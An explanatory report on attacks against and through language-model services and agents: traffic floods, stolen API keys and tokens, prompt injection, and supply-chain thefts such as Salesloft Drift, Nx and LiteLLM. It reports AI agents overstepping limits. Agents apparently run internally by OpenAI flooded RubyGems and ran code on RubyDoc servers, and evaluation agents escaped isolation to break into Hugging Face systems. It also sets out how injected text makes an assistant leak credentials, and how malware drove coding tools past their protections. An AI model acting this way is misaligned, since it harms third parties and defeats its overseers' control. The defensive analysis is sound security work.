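# Real attacks on and through language models and AI agents: service floods, stolen credentials and break-ins

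## AI services, agents and the ways they are attacked

A language model service is a large language model offered over a network, through an app or a programming interface. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit in which models process text, which is roughly a short word or part of one. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a shell or email, which takes actions in a loop towards a goal. Attackers target services to use expensive computing capacity that somebody else pays for, and they target agents because agents often have permission to read and change things inside a company. The attacks range from floods of traffic, which any website can suffer, to sentences hidden in an email that make an agent act against its owner's interests.

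### One request, from key to bill

When a company's program sends a question to Anthropic's Claude models, the request first crosses the public internet. Attackers can block requests there without an account or password by using a DDoS (distributed denial of service, a flood of traffic sent from many machines at once). Requests to Anthropic's servers first pass through the network company Cloudflare, which rejects oversized ones.

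The request carries an API key, a string that lets a program use the service and charges the use to the key's owner. Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a list of the ways a request can fail, gives a fair outline of the checks that follow. A revoked or expired key produces error 401, a billing problem 402, and a key without permission for what it asks 403. None of these checks establishes who is holding the key. A thief who copied it from a leaked file passes them as easily as the owner does, and this makes LLMjacking possible: the use of someone else's paid model access through stolen credentials or exposed servers. (A credential is any secret that proves identity to a system, such as a password or an API key.)

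According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, each organisation has a maximum number of requests per minute, separate maximums for input and output text tokens, and, on the standard tiers, a monthly spending cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000. Anthropic also limits how fast use can grow, so requests can fail during a sudden jump in use even if the organisation is below its other limits.

A request that passes waits in a queue. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, split what happens then into two phases: the server reads the whole prompt, then produces the answer one text token at a time. It works on many requests together, in repeated passes. The time for one pass is roughly

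T(X) = α + Xδ

where X is the number of requests in progress, α a fixed overhead and δ the average work that each request adds. An attacker can therefore slow everyone down by raising X, with more requests, or by raising δ, with heavier ones (long outputs cost more because every extra text token needs another pass). Ramani and Tantawi checked their model under light to moderate load, where its predictions of the average gap between text tokens were off by 5% for one model and 8% for another. It assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady rate, and they note that it underestimates waiting when traffic comes in bursts. A real flood would probably hurt more than the formula implies. When Anthropic's service has more work than it can take, it returns error 529, "overloaded".

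A stolen key can also run up the owner's bill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation may use 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens of the model per minute. A thief using a stolen key at both limits would spend $8 a minute and reach the $500 cap in a little over an hour, or somewhat later if the limit on growth slowed the start. The cap limits the owner's loss, but it also pauses the owner's access until the first day of the next month, unless the owner obtains a higher limit. Setting lower limits for each workspace, a subdivision of the account, partly solves this by preventing one leaked key from using up the whole organisation's allowance.

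### One agent task

An agent task is a string of such requests. In *RAISED* (2026), the model starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a list of tools. At each turn, it either calls a tool and receives the result or writes a final answer. An agent asked to chase overdue invoices might open the inbox, choose the accounting tool, look up a customer's account, read the result and draft a reminder. To enter the accounting system, it needs its own credential. This is usually an access token, often issued through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf.

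Each of these steps gives an attacker an opening. When the agent reads the inbox, the model takes in text written by strangers. The agent chooses tools by the names and descriptions their makers wrote, and *SPA* (2026) points out that a malicious description can bias the choice before the tool has returned anything. The result of a tool call goes back into the model's context, so one bad result can affect every later turn. It can also affect later sessions, because agents keep long-term memory in which a manipulation can persist, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents*.

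An agent's credentials are its most valuable part to an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two ways to abuse them. An attacker can steal the agent's keys and tokens, which is easiest where an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them badly. The attacker can also get the agent to use them on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that acts for someone who has none. This is harder to notice than theft because the audit log shows a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do. The agencies also describe an availability failure peculiar to agents, in which several of them keep replanning and handing work to one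 another until the system runs short of resources.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the model's input, and indirect when the attacker hides it in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), lists "hijacking" first among the exploits that agents may be susceptible to. Indirect prompt injection is one way to hijack an agent.

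Prompt injection is possible because the software around an agent joins the system prompt, the user's request and all the tool results into a single sequence of tokens before each turn. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, only markers show where one part ends and the next begins. The model then processes every part with the same mechanism. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the text after one marker than after another, but training only makes the model likely to do this, because nothing in the architecture enforces it.

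In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. David C argues that language models have no place for such a guarantee because they only predict the next token from the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve it, the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line are the same kind of input to the model.

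Having an agent ignore every instruction in what it reads would break ordinary work and would not stop every attack. *RAISED* gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that refused could not finish the task. Some attacks also contain no instruction. An agent may carry out exactly the steps its user wanted and still pay a criminal, if the account number it picked up along the way was the criminal's. *SPA* treats this case as an attack on the flow of data.

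*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. That statement is a claim rather than an order, and what matters is whether it is true. The researchers tested two injection-detecting filters on pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which in one version asserted an authority the user had never granted. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. In a separate test, attacks that adapted the story around a request succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that fell for fewer than 1% of fixed attacks. Newer models have since replaced those used in the experiments, such as GPT-5.4, but the gap between these success rates is a reason to distrust any defence that has been tested only against a fixed list of attacks.

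They also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can work, because an attacker can always invent a context in which the forbidden action would be right, and a rule strict enough to block the attack will also block honest requests. The argument holds only if the agent cannot check the claim when it decides. The example would not apply to an assistant that looked up the refund in the company's own approval records, though someone has to build that lookup for each kind of claim.

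Researchers therefore disagree more about how to address the weakness than about whether it exists. One approach uses training and filters to make the model harder to fool. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) surveys the results and finds partial reductions in risk but no general solution. The other approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits what it can then do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and having separate software check every action against a policy. The paper concedes that this is difficult because an agent has no fixed job. A phone app can declare its permissions once, but the right permissions for an agent change with each request, and somebody has to work them out from loosely worded instructions.

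### Three harms and three roles

The harms at issue are lost availability, stolen credentials and unauthorised access. Availability is lost when an attack exhausts a service's network, its computing capacity or its legitimate users' budget, so that those users cannot use it. Security engineers call this a denial of service. A credential counts as stolen once someone without a right to it has a usable copy, even if they never use it. Unauthorised access means reaching data or systems against the owner's wishes. It includes the confused deputy, where every technical check passes but the person who benefits had no right to the access.

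An AI system can also play three roles in an attack. It is the target when the attacker wants to disable it or use its paid capacity. It is the tool when a model does some of the attacker's work, such as searching for flaws or writing deceptive emails. It is the way in when the attacker goes through it to reach something else, as with an agent whose access token opens a company's files. One incident can involve all three. Some cases don't fit these roles well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations that escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents fit best under "tool", although no outside attacker was using them.

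### An invented office assistant

Suppose a furniture importer with forty staff has an assistant that reads the shared inbox, searches the company's document store and sends email. It does this with one access token that opens the whole store and never expires. Whoever installed the assistant left a settings file in the store, and the file contains that token and the API key for the model service.

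A stranger emails an invoice containing a few lines of hidden text. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, it treats the hidden lines as an instruction and sends the stranger the settings file, which contains two credentials, a token and an API key. The stranger uses the token to open the document store from another computer and read contracts and payroll records. This is unauthorised access, and the log attributes it to the assistant. If one of the documents contains a password for the accounting system, the stranger can enter that system too, a step known as lateral movement. The stranger also sells the API key. The buyers reach the monthly spending cap by the afternoon, which stops the assistant and an order-tracking program that used the same account.

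All of this follows from letting the assistant read a stranger's text while it has an employee's permissions. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party should have. This would have stopped the attack at the start, because the stranger had no right to search the store, so the assistant could not have searched it while handling the invoice. If that had failed, a short-lived token for a single folder would have kept the payroll records out of reach, and a separate spending limit would have kept the order-tracking program running.

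### Kinds of evidence, and three words for how strong it is

What anyone knows about such attacks comes from sources that see different parts of the picture.

| Kind of evidence | Main strength | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | The victim or provider knows what happened and in what order | It also decides what to publish, and may publish nothing |
| Reviews of logs | They record actions at the time, before anyone has a story to tell | They miss what nobody logged, and a misused identity looks normal |
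| Providers' threat reports | Providers can see how attackers use their models | Outsiders cannot check the selection, and use of other models is invisible |
| Decoy systems (honeypots) | Real attackers arrive without an invitation | They attract mostly opportunists, and there is no real victim |
| Demonstrations on live products | They prove that a flaw existed in something people used | They do not show that any criminal used it |
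| Controlled experiments | Others can repeat them, and they yield success rates | The test may be easier or harder than life, and models date quickly |
| Counts and surveys | They give some idea of scale | The totals depend on definitions and on who chooses to report |

Sources use the term "real-world" broadly. The security vendor Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* separates 16 research cases from 20 "real-world incidents". In one of the 20, companies planted prompts in web links so that AI assistants would recommend those companies. This did happen, but nobody lost a service, a credential or control of a system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven "real-world attacks", and the two it describes most fully are flaws in ChatGPT and Claude Code with no named victim. Detection can also be ambiguous, because a hidden instruction may be present without the model obeying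 it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) draws this distinction for injection detectors.

Here, an attack is "documented" if someone with first-hand evidence, such as the victim, the provider or an investigator who held the logs, reports that it struck a real system whose owner had not agreed to it. A honeypot provides evidence of what attackers attempt, but not of damage to a victim. "Demonstrated" means that researchers made the attack work, on a live product or in a laboratory, and that no victim is known. "Plausible" means that the attack follows from how the systems work, but nobody has demonstrated it in full. The importer's bad day and the thief who locks out a key's owner in an hour are both plausible in this sense.

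## Floods and outages in incident reports

### ChatGPT, November 2023

In November 2023 an apparent DDoS attack disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and two smaller products, according to OpenAI's running log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023). Engineers began investigating at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November and announced a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages continued. At 19:49 the company attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 the next day, a little over 25 hours after opening it, though service was intermittent, so the total downtime was shorter. OpenAI did not record in the log what finally restored service. Kelly reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack* that OpenAI told CNN the incident had not compromised any user information.

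OpenAI took almost eight hours to point to hostile traffic. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, a news summary, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, at first attributed the trouble to interest in features the company had announced that week. This was a reasonable guess, since real users and false traffic can both overload a service. OpenAI had also had a separate failure that morning. Its status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2023), record errors across all services from 5:42 to 7:16 and a fix for an unnamed problem.

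A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. Such a claim is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can take credit for an outage already in the news, but this group did have a record of similar attacks. In October 2024 US prosecutors unsealed charges accusing two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, of running it. Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024) counts more than 35,000 attacks by the group in a year, including some on hospitals and government offices. Krebs on Security (2024) lists OpenAI among the group's victims, alongside Microsoft, PayPal and Twitter. The brothers were arrested in March 2024, and the US government then seized the group's servers.

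The charges also undercut an earlier theory that Anonymous Sudan was a front for the Russian government, though an indictment is only an accusation. OpenAI inferred a flood from its own traffic and worded that conclusion cautiously. Anonymous Sudan is the suspected attacker because it claimed responsibility and the claim is consistent with its other attacks.

Floods of this kind are cheap. According to Krebs on Security, prosecutors allege that the group sold a package for shutting down internet providers in chosen countries at $500 an hour. The usual defence is upstream filtering, in which a company with much more network capacity than the target receives the traffic first, drops whatever looks like part of the flood and forwards the rest. Filtering works best against many similar requests, and less well against a few requests that each require a lot of computation, because the traffic volume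 then looks normal.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 27 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted new registrations, just as its free chatbot reached the top of Apple's US download chart. On its status page, DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and said existing users could log in as usual. The notice did not describe the attacks. XLab, a research group at the Chinese security firm Qi An Xin, later reported floods from two botnets (networks of hijacked machines), HailBot and RapperBot, but it is the only source for that finding.

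Like OpenAI in 2023, DeepSeek faced a surge of real interest and an apparent attack at the same time. It was certainly short of computing capacity, and on 6 February it stopped selling API credit because its servers could not keep up. Restricting registrations protects existing users whether attackers are opening accounts in bulk or too many honest newcomers are arriving at once, so the restriction does not show which problem was worse. It does little against a flood aimed at the network itself, because an attacker needs no account to send that traffic. DeepSeek would have needed upstream filtering to deal with such a flood.

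### AI systems as the source of the traffic

AI companies also send a lot of traffic to other people's websites, mostly through crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages for training models or answering questions. In January 2025 the security researcher Benjamin Flesch published an advisory on how an outsider could misuse ChatGPT's crawler. One part of OpenAI's service accepted a list of links and sent the crawler to fetch each one. According to Flesch, it did not check whether many of the links led to the same site or limit the number of links.

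This is a form of amplification. If one request makes a third party send n requests to a victim, it effectively multiplies the attacker's capacity by n. The traffic also comes from the third party's addresses, which hides the attacker and may get past a filter that trusts a well-known crawler. Flesch reported a flaw, not an attack on anyone, so the case counts as demonstrated. OpenAI could remove the multiplication, whatever the list contained, by capping how many requests the crawler sends to one site.

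Attackers can also take over AI computing equipment directly. In November 2025 the security firm Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay 2.0, aimed at Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. Ray accepted jobs without requiring a password because its developers intended it for closed networks. But some operators had connected it to the internet, which let the attackers submit their own jobs. Oligo found that they used the hijacked clusters mainly to mine cryptocurrency, but also to launch floods and search for more clusters to infect.

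Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, whether or not they had been hijacked. Oligo sells protection against such attacks and is the only source for the campaign. Still, the weakness is not in dispute. Ray's developers had warned against exposing it to the internet, and attackers could not have reached a cluster behind a firewall.

Ordinary crawling has probably cost website operators more than either of these. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs collecting material for AI. Bots made up 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. If the two measures are comparable, the average bot view was about 3.4 times as likely as a human one to be expensive:

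(0.65 / 0.35) ÷ (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 3.4

People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia caches near them, but crawlers read everything, including obscure pages that only the central servers hold.

In July 2024, Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month by fetching the same files again and again, at a cost of more than $5,000. When it blocked the crawlers that its filtering company identified as AI bots, traffic for downloaded files fell from about 800 to 200 gigabytes a day. No one meant to harm either site, so these are not attacks in the usual sense, though the difference may not matter much to a small operator. Limiting how fast each crawler can fetch pages would help, as would crawlers that skip unchanged files. A site can request a limit in its published crawling rules, but its own servers have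 to enforce the limit on crawlers that ignore those rules.

### RubyGems, May 2026

RubyGems is the public registry from which Ruby programmers download shared packages. On 11 May 2026 the security firm Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages there, according to its *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. The number grew overnight, and on 12 May the maintainers stopped accepting new accounts and described the traffic as a DDoS. Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, called the attack a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign" that used newly created accounts, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*.

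The flood stopped by 13 May, but registrations stayed closed until 16 May. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, the maintainers wanted to tighten limits on account creation and add a web application firewall, which filters requests by their content, before reopening. They therefore chose to accept some of the loss of availability to prevent something worse.

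Accounts of the flood's size differ widely. Mend writes of tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts. RubyGems reported removing more than 500. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, count more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. Some of the gap may come from counting different things, such as attempted uploads or published packages, but none of the three has reconciled the figures. Mend helps protect RubyGems, so it had a close view of the incident, but it also sells the product it credits with catching the flood.

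The purpose of the packages puzzled investigators at the time. The security firm Socket found that more than 150 of them stored public pages from British local government websites. Kitts and colleagues examined the packages and worked out how the pages got there. A separate site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for new gems, and it could run scripts supplied by a gem's author while doing so. Whoever published these packages used that feature to make RubyDoc's servers fetch web pages. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that one script carried the comment "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs via rubydoc.info worker". Running code on RubyDoc's servers for this purpose was unauthorised access, so the case is more than a flood.

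Some packages also tried to steal other users' API keys through a flaw in the RubyGems server that nobody had publicly reported. RubyGems patched the flaw more than two months later, after someone discovered it independently. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the thefts worked. Adlam writes in *RubyGems May Attack*, an article on a security vendor's blog, that RubyGems found no evidence that they did.

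In September 2026 Kitts and colleagues attributed all this to AI agents that OpenAI was running internally. Their evidence is of uneven strength:

- A detection program rated the packages it checked as entirely AI-written. This suggests that agents were at work, but not whose they were.
- Hundreds of package names contained "oai", fifteen packages gave "oai" as their author, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". Anyone can type these letters, and an OpenAI model run by an outside customer might use them too.
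- The packages resembled the work of agents that had taken over a German wiki in the same month to share answers to timed web-search tasks. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing, and it is the only one of the three pieces of evidence that points to OpenAI's own systems. But it is stronger for June than for May. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that the agents which uploaded 83 packages in June accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May agents accessed different files of a similar kind. They resemble the wiki agents mostly in their method, including a public page-reading service that 1,397 packages mention. Most of those packages must date from May, because few came later. However, other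 people's agents could use the same service.

The attribution is probably right but not established. The names and the methods both support it, and no one has offered a better explanation for such an odd target. However, Adlam reports that RubyGems has said its own evidence cannot confirm the attribution. Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning or to OpenAI's logs, which could settle the question. Muncaster (2026) nevertheless presented the attribution as confirmed in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

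According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison argues that, if so, the company either could not find the attack in its logs, even after other incidents gave it reason to look, or found it and did not disclose it. Both possibilities assume the attribution is correct. If it is, the maintainers spent days fighting a "major malicious attack" that no person had ordered, and a company that monitored its agents' outgoing traffic could have stopped it within hours.

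RubyGems already required new users to confirm an email address, but the agents got round that check. Limiting the number of accounts from one source, or the number of packages a new account could publish in its first days, would have slowed the flood without closing registration to everyone. Blocking outgoing connections from RubyDoc's build servers would have removed the apparent reason for the uploads. The agents, or others like them, uploaded five more packages on 26 and 27 May, ten days after registration reopened, and returned again in June. Both later waves were much smaller than the first, which may be a sign that the new limits worked, although the agents' tasks may also have changed.

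### Outages without an attacker

Even a well-founded report of an attack can leave its cause unresolved for months. Without such a report, an outage is very poor evidence of an attack. ChatGPT failed again on 21 November 2023, less than two weeks after the apparent DDoS. The two outages would have looked much the same to users, but OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* attributes the second to database maintenance.

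The maintenance made two read replicas fail at once. Read replicas are copies of a database that answer queries in place of the main database, and these two supported the service that checks users' identities. At the peak, 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. Engineers could not revive the replicas or start replacements in other regions, and service returned only after they and their supplier brought two new replicas online. Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) found some users still reporting problems after OpenAI had announced the recovery.

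OpenAI has since described similar failures. OpenAI (2026) attributes an outage on 19 July 2026 to maintenance of its cloud infrastructure. It blames login failures two days later on maintenance that a supplier carried out unintentionally.

| Date | What failed | Duration | Cause OpenAI gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 November 2023, morning | All services | 1 h 34 min | A problem it did not name |
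| 8–9 November 2023 | ChatGPT, API and two other products | About 25 h, on and off | Traffic resembling a DDoS |
| 21 November 2023 | Up to 75% of ChatGPT requests | 3 h 33 min | Database maintenance |
| 19 July 2026 | Some ChatGPT conversations and coding requests | 57 min | Cloud maintenance |
| 21 July 2026 | New logins | 22 min and 10 min | A supplier's unintended maintenance |

These few incidents can't be used to estimate how often attacks cause outages. All three maintenance failures involved databases used to check who users are. The models themselves mostly kept working. On 21 November 2023 the API functions that generate text were only slightly affected, and on 21 July 2026 people who had already logged in could carry on.

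Unusual traffic is better evidence of an attack than an outage is, but it can mislead too. In another ChatGPT outage, OpenAI found that a brief loss of database capacity had led its own internal services to repeat their failed requests, and the repeats then added to the load. Suppose that a fraction p of attempts fail, independently of one another, and that a program tries each request up to k times. The average number of attempts per request is

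(1 − pᵏ) / (1 − p)

This comes to about 2.7 with four tries and p at 0.75, the worst failure rate of November 2023. The servers would receive nearly three times their normal load when they were least able to handle it. An engineer can distinguish this surge of retries from a hostile flood by checking where the requests come from and whether traffic rose before or after the first failures, but outsiders usually have neither fact. OpenAI ended this outage by adding capacity and redistributing traffic, and a limit on retries would have kept it smaller.

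The same problem of inference came up on a national scale in November 2026, when a run of outages in the United States led many people to suspect a coordinated attack. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, go through them:

- On 11 November Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
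- On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all US flights for more than four hours. Officials explained that work to replace copper wire with fibre had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system.
- On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, and United Airlines had a separate fault.
- On 17 November Apple blamed an internal update for disruption to its services, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed during maintenance.

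The government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. The denial is credible because most of the organisations gave specific and different causes, although officials can be wrong about this early on and have reasons to be reassuring. The aviation agency did have a flood, but its own engineers had started it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report, from an anonymous source, an intrusion into an unclassified CIA system in the same period, but nothing connects it to the outages.

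If Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is right, AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the outages. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Clayton said that some NSA systems did not come back up after this patching. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

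### A second provider

A company that depends on a language model often can't tell during an outage whether an attack caused it. If the company can switch to another provider, it doesn't need to know. Suppose two services are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures were independent, they would be down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year.

Real failures are not fully independent. Two providers may use the same cloud or filtering company, and when one goes down, its customers move to the other all at once. Limits on sudden growth in use, such as Anthropic's, can also hinder a customer that moves all its work in one step. A company that relies on a second provider therefore has to send it some ordinary traffic in advance and test the switch. It also has to protect a second API key.

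## Credentials stolen through AI suppliers and connected applications

A key for a second provider is one more secret to protect, and AI products already collect many. An assistant that answers a sales team's questions has to read the customer records. Because it runs unattended, its owner gives it a standing access token. Mail, shared files and source code each require another token. The assistant's maker often stores all its customers' tokens together.

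Companies that use several models often add a gateway, a program that passes requests to many providers so that developers can switch models without rewriting their software. The gateway holds an API key for each provider, and thieves can resell these keys as cheap model access. Breaking into a gateway supplier can give attackers access to hundreds of companies at once. This is a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a supplier they already trust.

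### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to deal with potential customers. Companies can connect it to Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export those records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the primary account, written by Google's threat intelligence staff, and it starts when the attackers already had the tokens. Salesloft later traced the theft to intruders who had entered its account on GitHub, a site for storing code, months earlier and then reached Drift's cloud systems.

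The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce accepted them and gave the attackers the access that each customer had given Drift. The attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. They counted the records of each type and then exported them in bulk, including user lists and support cases. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the exported data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases were useful for this because people paste passwords into them when they ask for help.

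Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Confirming what the attackers took from each one requires logs, since a stolen token shows only what they could open. On 28 August Google added that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. The attackers' identity is less clear. The security vendor Field Effect reports that Google suspected a group based in China, while an extortion group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility.

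Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August. The next day, it and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access tokens and refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that an application exchanges for new access tokens. By then the attackers had been exporting data for up to twelve days. They had deleted the records of their export jobs, but the logs remained, so customers could still find out what data had been stolen.

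Customers could have noticed the theft sooner by checking where connections came from. Of the 20 internet addresses that Google published, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and the other two belonged to rented cloud servers. Drift's servers presumably had no reason to use Tor. Customers could probably have stopped the exports by accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's usual addresses, and an alert for Tor connections would have exposed many of them.

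### Nx, August 2025

The next theft began on developers' computers. Nx is a tool for building large programs, and developers download it about four million times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Its maintainers published new versions with an npm token that an automated GitHub workflow could use. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) explains that a weakness in the workflow let outsiders steal the token.

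The project had introduced the weakness on 21 August, in a contribution that the security vendor Snyk thinks was generated by Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Three days later, the attackers altered the workflow so that it sent them the token. They began publishing malicious versions of Nx late on 26 August, and these stayed online for just over five hours, according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025).

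A script in the malicious versions ran as soon as a developer installed one. It collected passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and checked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it prompted the tool to list files likely to contain secrets. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) adds that the script started the tools with a setting that bypassed their built-in protections. The script then posted what it found to a new public page in the victim's GitHub account.

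It is hard to tell how much the AI tools contributed, because the malware also searched the disk with ordinary code, and none of the published totals separates the secrets the AI tools found from the rest. Using the tools may have made the malware somewhat harder to detect, since a scanner that looks for malicious code could overlook a request written in plain English.

Because the stolen files were public, outsiders could count them and other thieves could read them. BeyondMachines cites the security firm Wiz, which found more than 1,000 working GitHub tokens, dozens of working cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files. Another vendor's summary, Hive Pro's *s1ngularity Nx Supply Chain Attack*, reports that more than 6,700 private code repositories were exposed. The repository count measures the damage better, because one working token can give access to all the code its owner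 has written.

Removing the malicious versions from npm stopped new infections, but each affected developer still had to replace the secrets that had already leaked. The maintainers could have prevented the attack by keeping the publishing token out of any workflow that outsiders could trigger. Turning off automatic install scripts would have protected developers from this attack. Confining the AI tool to a project folder would have helped less, because the malware was already running with the developer's own permissions.

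### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to Willison (2026), LiteLLM's developers checked their code with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had recently compromised. Trivy ran in the same automated pipeline that held LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and the attackers probably copied them there. The developers' summary in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* gives the same likely explanation. Investigators attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

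The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the settings where programs usually keep API keys. On a machine that runs a gateway, those settings may include a key for every model provider the company uses. The malware also installed a backdoor, which Schaumann (2026) warned other developers about the next day in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

The attackers were discovered because of a mistake in the second version, which kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch. The security vendor Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first malicious version appeared. No deliberate check caught the malware that morning. Trend Micro, another vendor, argues that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed, which seems too strong, since someone would probably have found it eventually.

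Estimates of its reach depend heavily on how long the packages were available. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* gives a window from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC and about 3.4 million downloads on a normal day. If downloads arrive evenly, that makes

3,400,000 × 5.35 / 24 ≈ 760,000

Other accounts give a window of about 40 minutes, which would reduce the figure to about 94,000, but so short a window is hard to reconcile with the discovery time Integrity360 gives. Neither number is a count of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many of them request a fixed older version.

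Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, is the only company whose breach is clearly tied to LiteLLM. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, describes it as the first confirmed victim. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, Mercor called itself one of thousands of affected firms, but it had an obvious reason to say so, and few others have come forward. Hartman also mentions an investigation at the software company Databricks and a release of data from the drug maker AstraZeneca, but as part of TeamPCP's wider campaign, which went well beyond LiteLLM.

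The extortion group Lapsus$ published a sample of what it said were Mercor's internal messages and support tickets. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody has explained how Lapsus$ got data from an attack attributed to TeamPCP. Lapsus$ may have bought or received stolen credentials, or it may have broken in separately.

The data then seems to have helped another group of outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. Tom's Hardware reports that the group guessed the model's online location, using information from the Mercor breach about how Anthropic named its models. They must also have had some way past the login, because the location alone would not have let them in. If the report is right, a flaw in a security scanner ended up weakening the protection of a restricted model three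 organisations away.

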